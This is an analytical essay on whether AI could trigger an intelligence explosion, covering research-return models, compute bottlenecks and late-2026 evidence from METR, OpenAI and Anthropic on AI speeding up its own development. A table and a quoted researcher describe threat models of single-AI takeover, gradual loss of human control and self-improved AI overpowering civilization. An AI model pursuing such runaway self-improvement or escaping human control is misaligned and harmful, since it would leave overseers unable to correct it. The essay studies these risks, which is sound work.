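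Smith shares this uncertainty but draws a much less comforting conclusion. In November 2026 he wrote on Noahpinion that it isn't obvious why an intelligence explosion would be more dangerous than the progress already under way, or how people would tell the two apart. He notes that nobody counts AI's recent leap in mathematics as such an explosion. He expects that if AI keeps improving at the present rate, it will exceed people in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

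Smith had already explained why he cared more about how intelligent AI becomes than how fast it gets there. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (Smith, 2026), he describes a bite from his pet rabbit and observes that a tiger would have killed him. People mostly keep animals they can overpower, and they have never had to live with anything more intelligent than themselves. The comparison doesn't show what goals a more intelligent machine would have, but it does explain why the pace may matter less than the result, since a tiger that grows slowly is just as dangerous once it is grown.

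Naam partly agrees in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, since he expects AI progress to be incredibly rapid compared with nearly any other technology.

Smith adds that steady improvement in a machine can affect the economy abruptly, because firms adopt a technology when it becomes worth paying for. Suppose a machine costs twice as much as a worker and its price falls by a fifth each year. After three years it still costs slightly more than the worker, and after four it costs about 18 percent less. Every employer with the same costs would want to switch during the fourth year, even though the price fell at the same rate as before. Smith points to research on electrification and computerised machinery, which found rapid local productivity gains that were soon complete. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that machines become worth paying for at different times in different industries,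 so the total effect could still take decades.

His claim goes too far in one respect. He objects to slowing AI partly because safety research might keep up with steady progress but not with an explosion. If so, an explosion is more dangerous. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, fears such an explosion. Mother Jones quotes her as expecting that AI systems produced by a self-improvement loop could develop new weapons very quickly and easily overpower human civilization.

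| Danger | With steady progress | What an explosion would change |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Grows as more people gain access to capable systems | Less time to build defences |
| Accidents and dependence | Grow as people automate infrastructure | Fairly little, since rebuilding infrastructure takes years |
| Lost work | Spreads as machines become cheaper than workers | Less time to retrain people or change taxes |
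| Concentrated power | Owners gain wealth and influence, but rivals can keep up | One developer could get far ahead of all the others |
| Gradual loss of control | Continues as people delegate more decisions | Could happen in a laboratory before most people use the system |
| Takeover by a single AI | Difficult, because others have time to respond | Much easier |

Doubting an intelligence explosion therefore makes a sudden takeover seem less likely, more than it does the other dangers. For those, it mainly means people have more time to respond. That time helps only if they use it, and a slow decline is easier to ignore than a sudden one. Thorstad expects people to learn and react as AI improves. Christiano was less sure, because a society that fixes every small failure may never see one large enough to make it change course.

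### The charge of distraction

Many researchers think these long-term questions distract from harm AI is already doing. Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, made this complaint in the Popular Science article *What happens if AI grows smarter than humans?*, published around the time of the first chatbot boom. Models were producing racist, sexist and false statements, he said, and their output often conflicted with copyright and privacy law. He thought a science-fiction goal was more exciting to talk about than these problems. He also objected that nobody had defined human-level AI consistently enough to study it.

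Thorstad also argues that belief in the singularity helped shift charitable giving from global health and development toward preventing AI catastrophe. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an Into AI Safety interview, he argues for concentrating on poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism. This is a more serious criticism than the complaint about attention, because a donor can't spend the same money on both malaria and AI safety.

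How much weight the complaint deserves depends partly on how likely and how distant the long-term dangers are, and the complaint doesn't establish either. Hertling compared waiting for human-level AI before preparing for it with refusing to build any defence against asteroids until one is clearly heading for Earth. Thorstad's point about outdated safety methods is the natural reply, since astronomers know roughly what an asteroid will be like, while AI researchers have often been wrong about their next systems.

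Preparing for gradual dangers conflicts less with addressing present problems than preparing for a sudden takeover does. A government that wants to limit the harm from lost work or manipulated crime figures has to deal with problems that exist now. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one route from widespread use of AI to job losses and then to people who can't afford basic necessities. On this account, much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. The research on verification and transparency that the AAAI panel wanted would help patients and borrowers today, as well as people who may later have to supervise much stronger systems. Research on containing a superintelligence has fewer immediate uses, so its value depends much more on whether runaway self-improvement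 is possible.

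## Whether gains in AI research feed on themselves

Whether runaway self-improvement is possible depends largely on the returns to research, r. Naam could only guess at r in 2014, but economists have since estimated it from past progress. Several of their estimates are so close to 1, the value that separates acceleration from slowdown, that using different data or changing one assumption can move an estimate from one side of 1 to the other.

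### The condition on r

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of work it does with a given amount of computing power, and let R be all the research effort that has gone into it so far. Suppose A grows as R^r. To double A, researchers have to multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. That is 1.78 times as much if r is 1.2, and 2.69 times as much if r is 0.7.

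If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of software efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research a month. The next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times the work, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last one. At r = 1, the doublings come at regular intervals. If r is higher, the intervals shrink and progress accelerates, because research capacity grows faster than the difficulty, even though each doubling is harder than the last. The intervals lengthen if r is below 1.

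If the first doubling takes six months, the intervals in months are:

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second doubling | 5.3 | 6 | 8.1 |
| Third doubling | 4.8 | 6 | 10.9 |
| Fourth doubling | 4.2 | 6 | 14.6 |
| Tenth doubling | 2.1 | 6 | 87 |
| All ten together (about a thousandfold gain) | 38 | 60 | 321 |

With r at 1.2, each interval is about 11 percent shorter than the last, so the infinite series adds up to 6 ÷ (1 − 0.891), or about 55 months, at which point efficiency would in theory become infinite. With r at 0.7, the intervals run to about 6, 8, 11 and 15 months. Efficiency keeps rising, but a thousandfold gain takes nearly 27 years, compared with about three years when r is 1.2.

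The value of r doesn't determine how fast the process starts. If AI took over research and the first doubling took only one month, the first four doublings would take less than seven months even with r at 0.7. They take about 20 months in the example with r at 1.2. A process that is slowing down can therefore move faster than an accelerating one for a while, and people living through either might have trouble telling which it was.

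This derivation also assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, but in practice they duplicate some of one another's work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies to AI a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. The model has one term for duplication and another for ideas becoming harder to find, and r is the ratio of the two. Duplication leaves the threshold at 1 but reduces the acceleration. Suppose r is still 1.2, but doubling the number of researchers multiplies their progress by only 1.4. Each interval is then less than 6 percent shorter than the last, and they add up to about 110 months instead of 55.

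### Why the series would end before infinity

Hardly anyone who uses these equations expects efficiency to become infinite. A fixed set of chips can perform only so many operations a second, and any piece of research needs some minimum number of operations, so efficiency must have a ceiling. In the example with r at 1.2, efficiency would have to rise about 35-trillion-fold before a doubling took a single day. If the ceiling were a millionfold gain, growth would stop after the twentieth doubling, about 50 months in, and that last doubling would take about 20 days.

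Human population once grew in a similar way. The economist Michael Kremer found that for most of the past million years, its percentage growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. Growth of this kind would reach infinity at a fixed date if it continued, but population growth slowed in the later twentieth century.

A less obvious limit is the time each round of improvement takes, because developers have to train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this the generation time and shows that growth can't reach infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks toward zero. If each round takes at least three months, there can be at most twenty rounds in five years, and twenty finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. Even so, if rounds took three months and efficiency doubled in the first, quadrupled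 in the second, rose eightfold in the third and so on, it would be about 69 billion times higher after two years. A minimum generation time therefore rules out a mathematical singularity but still allows explosive growth in the ordinary sense.

The equation also describes efficiency, not intelligence. Doubling A lets a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, or the same number twice as fast, but it doesn't make them cleverer. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since automated researchers could also spend some of their effort on becoming more intelligent. That is reasonable if adding more researchers can always make up for their limitations. Otherwise, a labour explosion might slow to a stop even with r above 1.

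### Ideas that become harder to find

The best-known evidence on returns to research outside AI comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. They compared the rate of progress in several industries with the number of researchers, and found that steady progress required more and more of them. The number needed to keep doubling the transistors on a chip at the usual pace had risen more than 18-fold since the early 1970s. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

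Skeptics often cite this result from Bloom and his colleagues, which shows that research gets harder. If each gain takes more research than the last, a fixed number of human researchers can't speed progress up or even keep it steady. But the result doesn't show that r is below 1. An 18-fold rise over roughly twenty doublings means that each doubling took only about 16 percent more research than the one before. If better chips had themselves done the research, so that each doubling also doubled the workforce, progress would have accelerated sharply. It didn't, because chips in those decades couldn't do the work of chip designers. The dispute about AI is over how fast research gets harder compared with how fast the workforce grows when the technology itself does the research.

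Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this reasoning to AI software in 2025. They divided the rate at which software efficiency had doubled by the growth of research inputs, and put r between 1 and 4, assuming that AI would do all the research. Davidson and Thomas Houlden applied the same method to progress in computer vision, Ege Erdil and colleagues to computer chess, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill to both vision and language models. Tadepalli (2026) compares these estimates with a new one, based mainly on the falling cost of running language models, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

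| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Software doubling times and research inputs | None given | 1 to 4 | From equally long to 41% shorter |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 11% shorter |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 15% longer |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 28% shorter |
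| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 13% shorter |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 4% shorter |

The last column gives the result for the central value or, if there isn't one, for both ends of the range. Most central values point to acceleration, but four of the six ranges include values above and below 1.

I give these estimates only moderate weight, because they come from years in which AI companies were adding chips as well as people. If some of the progress came from running more experiments, crediting it all to researchers overstates their productivity. Suppose efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers doubles. If we count only researchers, r is about 1.6, well above what explosive growth requires. Now suppose the computing power for experiments also triples each year, and that chips and people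 contribute equally to research. The return to total research effort is then about 1.2, but only half of that effort can grow once the number of chips is fixed. The same record of progress would then imply a slowdown, with each doubling of efficiency taking about 24 percent longer than the last.

### Whether researchers can replace chips

Even assuming equal contributions may be too favourable, because that lets extra labour make up for missing experiments indefinitely. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits the rate of progress.

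If a laboratory where labour and experimental computing power count equally gets 100 times the labour but no more chips, its research output rises about 30-fold with an elasticity of 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, output doesn't quite double, and it would never more than double even with an unlimited number of researchers. In the optimistic case, clever researchers can design small experiments that answer large questions, while in the pessimistic case, most ideas eventually need a large test run that reasoning can't replace.

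Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity from AI companies' choices. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If companies can easily substitute one for the other, they should have responded by buying far more computing power per employee.

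Computing power per employee rose by about 2.6 percent for each 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of computing power. This suggests that labour and computing power are good substitutes, and that a shortage of chips wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion.

But the most advanced models also grew enormously over those years, and researchers may not learn much about a large model from an experiment on a small one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version that uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its best models. The estimated elasticity fell to about −0.1. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. In that case, software alone could produce an explosion only if ideas became so much easier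 to find that human researchers could have set one off by themselves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

Data from the same companies therefore support either answer, depending on how one counts experiments. The second version seems to me closer to how AI research works, since developers do care whether a method works at full scale. But its data are worse, with only 27 observations, one per company per year, and figures for research computing power that are mostly guesses. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They point out that this amounts to assuming the number of large experiments never changed, which could make the second estimate badly wrong.

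Later evidence casts doubt on the ratio. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. The two figures may be based on different definitions of training. An error in the ratio would matter little if the ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

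A laboratory could settle much of this by giving randomly chosen teams more staff or more computing power and comparing what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this experiment but admit it would be expensive. They also propose asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If most said that doubling the researchers alone would hardly help, that would be fairly strong evidence for the bottleneck.

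### How strong the loop is now

The condition on r describes what would happen if AI did all the research. It doesn't yet, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the existing feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. In this loop, more efficient software produces a more capable model, which makes researchers more productive, and their extra work makes the software more efficient again. Progress accelerates by itself only if the product of the strengths of these three steps is greater than 1.

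They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines many tests into one score for each model. Judging by past models, doubling software efficiency should add about 4.5 points. For the return to research, they take an estimate that efficiency triples every year and assume that research inputs do too, so the strength of that step is exactly 1. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point of capability would then have to make research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would have to make the company's research about 15 percent more productive.

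To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies at the time hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said a more recent Claude model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, or three fifths of what is needed. The true figure may well be lower, since people probably overstate how much AI helps them.

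The calculation could be wrong about how fast efficiency or research inputs are growing. The tripling of efficiency comes from work published in 2024, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold yearly progress across the whole development process. Using that figure and leaving the other values unchanged would lower the threshold from 15 percent to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. Research inputs may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

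The recent effect may be larger than the 9 percent average. If AI made researchers only 1.5 times as productive over the first 10 of the 16 points, and the rest of the fourfold gain came with the last 6, each of those 6 would have raised productivity by about 18 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. A randomised trial that gave some researchers a newer model and others an older one would be much better evidence than a survey, provided it measured finished research and not lines of code.

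Even if the loop crossed the threshold, it might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI could cause a "growth spurt" by quickly improving one part of a process while the rest stays the same. If two steps each use half the computing power and AI cuts what one of them needs by a factor of 100, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room to improve. Code that already gets half the possible performance out of a chip can improve by a factor of two at most.

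But better models also bring in more revenue, which companies spend on chips and data that improve the next models. Cunningham and colleagues left this effect out of their calculation because it works more slowly. With it included, a software loop with a strength of 0.6 could be part of a larger loop that does accelerate.

### Naam's estimate

In his September 2026 essay, Naam is more skeptical than Cunningham and colleagues. He writes that on the best current data, the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away." That puts its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2, on a scale where 1 is self-sustaining. In terms of Yudkowsky's chain reaction, each advance would lead to 0.1 to 0.2 of another, for a total of only 1.1 to 1.25 times the original advance. At a strength of 0.6, the total would be 2.5 times the original. In both cases, AI would speed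 up AI research without causing an explosion.

Much of the gap could come from different estimates of how much AI helps researchers. Cunningham and colleagues used a fourfold gain, which they consider very likely too high. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers thought AI had made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. With those numbers in the same calculation, the loop would have to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range. His full range corresponds to AI having made research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. These values are plausible, but a survey of people's impressions can't show which is right.

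Naam also cites OpenAI's records of its own research as evidence that the loop is weak. They show its models completing 80 percent of tasks without help only when the tasks would take a person about 15 minutes, far less than benchmarks suggest. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but he thinks a runaway would require accelerating returns and probably a major conceptual breakthrough. More autonomous models therefore wouldn't by themselves prove him wrong.

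He also says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. His estimate and that of Cunningham and colleagues predate METR's November report that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before. If AI caused most of that speed-up, as METR thinks, a strength of 0.1 will be hard to defend.

### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli, an economist at GovAI, makes a more basic objection, which is that these models usually treat research labour as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency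 is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

An explosion then requires AI both to become more efficient and to take on new tasks. Without the second, the tasks left to people limit research output. If tasks can substitute for one another to the degree Tadepalli assumes, an AI that can do half of them can multiply research output by at most about 6, even with unlimited computing power. At 90 percent of tasks, the limit is about 370. If tasks couldn't substitute for one another at all, the limits would be 2 and 10.

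Greater capability without greater efficiency fails for a different reason. If a company's chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers and its AI learns to do more kinds of task, the company has to spread the same 1,000 researchers' worth of work across more tasks. Only greater efficiency adds to the automated workforce, much as population growth adds to a human one.

No one has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Since 2023 time horizons have doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. The calculation also depends on how research work divides between short and long tasks. If the division resembles that of the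 96 tasks in METR's test, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that people still do. Together these figures give a return on capability of 3.45, far above the threshold of 1.

Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency relies mainly on the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Excluding the effect of better hardware, that price fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Tadepalli combines this with three estimates based on training and concludes that efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Research staff grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, so the return on efficiency is 1.07, just above the threshold.

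Because every input is uncertain, Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. Efficiency passed its threshold in 56 percent of the runs and capability in 85 percent. Both passed in 49 percent, and only those runs count as an explosion. The 49 percent depends on which ranges one considers plausible, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. Tadepalli also warns that data this noisy can't support a precise probability even if the model is right.

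The result depends most on how fast efficiency improves. Among the fifth of runs where efficiency improved most slowly, none produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate would remove about 45 percent of the uncertainty over whether an explosion occurs, while learning everything else in the model would remove 24 percent.

Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten, largely because some improvements only help large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scales contributed a factor of 2,700, and the rest only about 2.6. If the smaller factor were the right measure, the return on efficiency would be about 0.1, which would rule out an explosion on fixed chips. The test-score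 measure alone would give a return of nearly 1.4. Tadepalli prioritizes the test-score estimate because it measures the cost of running models, which determines how many automated researchers a company can have. That seems right to me, though the estimate comes from a small set of models over about a year and a half.

The capability estimate is high, but it also has a weakness, because it assumes that progress on METR's tasks matches progress on real research. Naam notes that OpenAI's models did about as well on the company's own research tasks in July as they had over the first seven months of the year as a whole. Staff may have given the models harder tasks as they improved, but if the models made little progress on ordinary research in those months, the return on capability could be much lower than 3.45.

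Tadepalli also leaves out experiments' need for computing power, which is enough to prevent an explosion in the less favourable version of Whitfill and Wu's model. Including this need could only reduce the 49 percent. In Tadepalli's model, AI also never takes over research completely, and an AI with better research judgement than any human counts only as a more efficient worker. The AI Futures Project expects such judgement to drive much of the acceleration, so including it could raise the figure. Companies could replace some of this guesswork by publishing how much computing power each new model needs to match the previous model's scores, and how much they spent on staff and experiments to achieve that.

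## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

The strength of the loop depends heavily on how much AI already helps researchers. Until recently, outsiders had to guess this from surveys and test scores. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how their staff use AI, and Anthropic let METR examine a large amount of internal data. Both sides now cite these measurements, sometimes the same ones.

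A company can speed up its research with AI without setting off an intelligence explosion. Suppose its models gain 15 points a year on a capabilities index until a new coding tool doubles the pace. If the tool never improves, the models gain 30 points a year from then on. They reach every later milestone sooner, but the pace rises only once. In an intelligence explosion, better models would speed up research more, so the yearly gain might rise from 30 points to 45 and then 70.

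Whether AI speeds up research is a separate question from whether it can do research without people. A company could double its research pace while people still choose every experiment, and a fully automated laboratory might be no faster than the staff it replaced. But if people still do some essential work at their old speed, that work limits how fast the company can go. A doubling is therefore weak evidence of an intelligence explosion unless the pace is still rising or AI could soon finish whole projects alone.

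### OpenAI's research tasks

Naam's best evidence is OpenAI's record of its own research tasks, published in September 2026 in *Research acceleration*. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person and recorded how often its models completed them with and without help. The models' unaided success rate fell to 80 percent at a task length of about 15 minutes. Naam points out that even on tasks of less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help only 86 percent of the time.

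Models appear far more capable on coding benchmarks. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could complete 80 percent of coding tasks that take people three hours. Naam extends this estimate to newer models using Epoch AI's rule of thumb that task length doubles with every five points on the ECI. This gives about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. *AI 2027* had also forecast about 11 hours for July 2026, 44 times OpenAI's figure. Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest, and that people should be wary of calling *AI 2027* "on track".

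A project that takes weeks contains many 15-minute steps. If a model got each step right 80 percent of the time and could never repair a mistake, it would get through an eight-hour day without help about once in 1,260 attempts. OpenAI's models appear to do much better. In September, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that people had to step in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the models completed successfully. The models evidently completed the rest alone, but this figure excludes failed tasks.

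Naam acknowledges that the figures and the benchmarks aren't directly comparable. Benchmark tasks usually come with clear instructions and an automatic score, while a researcher may give a model a vague problem in a huge body of code. The figures also stop in July, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. And they record how often the models succeed without help, whereas someone who corrects a model twice during a day's work may still finish in half the time. The figures are good evidence that OpenAI needed people to run its research in the first half of 2026, but poor evidence of how much faster those people were working.

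OpenAI drew a much more hopeful conclusion, announcing that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI and Naam can both be right, because the intern works under human direction and Naam's conclusion is about what the models do without supervision.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic sorts its own research work by how much Claude contributes. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude still works under human supervision when it leads. Naam notes that the models collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it autonomously.

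In thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Benjamin Todd extends this trend and projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. These dates depend heavily on the curve used to extend the trend. From 1 percent in February and 26 percent in August, a straight line reaches 51 percent the following February, while an S-curve reaches 92 percent.

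The index has other weaknesses. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a share of the work doesn't show how important that work is. The last part to automate may also be the hardest. Anthropic wrote in June that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its judgement about which goals to pursue. If those gaps persist, Claude could lead most of the work while people still determined how fast the company found good ideas.

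### Two rejected studies

Kirgis and colleagues tested this kind of judgement in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents the research questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't simply recall the answers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the people who had written the original papers judged the results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol.

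This fits Anthropic's account of a model that is better at running experiments than at deciding what to do. The design is closer to real research than a benchmark with an answer key is. But two studies can't establish a success rate, since agents that produced acceptable work half the time would fail both a quarter of the time. The judges also had their own answers to compare with, so they were experts on the question but perhaps not neutral. The study gives good reason to doubt that agents could reliably do open-ended research in July, but it doesn't show how much time they could save a researcher who chose the direction.

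### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and what might stop it. According to the account thezvi quotes, they saw scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees.

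METR measured progress mainly with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A steady rise on such an index already represents exponential improvement, and METR found that this improvement had sped up.

Its overall judgement, a rough doubling with a range of 1.3 to 3, is less exact. This estimate moved Lifland and colleagues' forecasts, but it covers only well-specified tasks and is relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026) also mention disagreements within METR's team in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

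Much of the evidence comes from models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had already reported a 1.7-fold speed-up in its documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). thezvi says that, based on public models alone, one could argue that the rate jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and didn't otherwise change.

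### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls this very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues inferred from these figures that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In terms of Yudkowsky's chain reaction, a lasting speed-up of that size implies a loop strength of a little over 0.4. That is at least twice Naam's estimate but well short of the 1 needed for an explosion.

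Anthropic's staff gave much larger figures. In informal polls on the company's internal Slack chat, people using its best model in October said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. Taken literally, the polls would support the skeptics. If making some work 12 times faster only doubles the pace of progress, about 45 percent of the process hasn't sped up at all, and even infinitely fast work on the rest would make the whole process only 2.2 times as fast. But the polls concern the newest model, whose effect on progress may not have shown up yet.

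Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, based his argument on the amount of code instead (Kwa 2026). Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. In one common model, eight times the code doubles total output if coding is a third of the work, and multiplies it by 2.8 if coding is half. The argument depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

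METR also looked for anything that would stop progress over the next 12 months, and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments. This contradicts the more pessimistic estimates of Whitfill and Wu, in which extra research labour is nearly useless without more large experiments. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data, and it isn't confident in its conclusion.

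Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check this part of the assessment, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable worry, but METR acknowledges that the public now has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free access to their models.

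### One doubling or more to come

Even if METR's figures are right, they don't show that the pace will rise again. The writer nostalgebraist posted a skeptical reply in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments that began in 2024. The best ECI scores across all companies started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in many written steps before they answer, and developers train them by rewarding correct results. The speed-up was in OpenAI's scores, and it let the company overtake its rivals. Anthropic's scores show no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025.

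Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. So nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speed-up, which came a year later, shouldn't have the same cause.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lends this some support. In April, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress and tested how well each curve predicted scores left out of the fitting. Three of the measures had accelerated. A pair of straight lines predicted those three best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. A curve that rises to infinity on a fixed date, as a literal singularity would, wasn't the best predictor. But several accelerating curves did well enough on individual measures that Epoch AI couldn't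 settle on a precise rate.

The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no other tools, and developers haven't focused on training models for those conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier data, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. METR likewise worries that the AECI may overstate progress on messier work.

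The reply from nostalgebraist is more convincing about late 2025 than about October 2026. METR agrees that AI wasn't the only important cause at first, but thinks AI's contribution has grown since. Anthropic had also released a model with a reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so nostalgebraist's explanation requires Anthropic to have expanded this kind of training much later than OpenAI did. METR saw internal data on this, but the public can't use it to decide between the two accounts.

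Skeptics can also point to scores from the whole industry. If AI assistance were the main cause, other companies with good coding agents should be speeding up too. Epoch AI's figures from September 2026 show the best public scores rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, they rose by about 16 points a year, which is only slightly faster. The comparison isn't quite fair, since METR's estimate for Anthropic includes unreleased models, and other companies may also have better models than they show.

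With so few models, a jump is also hard to tell from a change of slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude to redraw METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits quite well. At METR's trend of about 29 points a year, the two readings would differ by only about 4 points after another year, while what appear to be two versions of a single model already differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points. A second doubling would be much easier to see, because if the pace doubled again gradually over the next year, Anthropic's models would gain about 42 points instead of 29.

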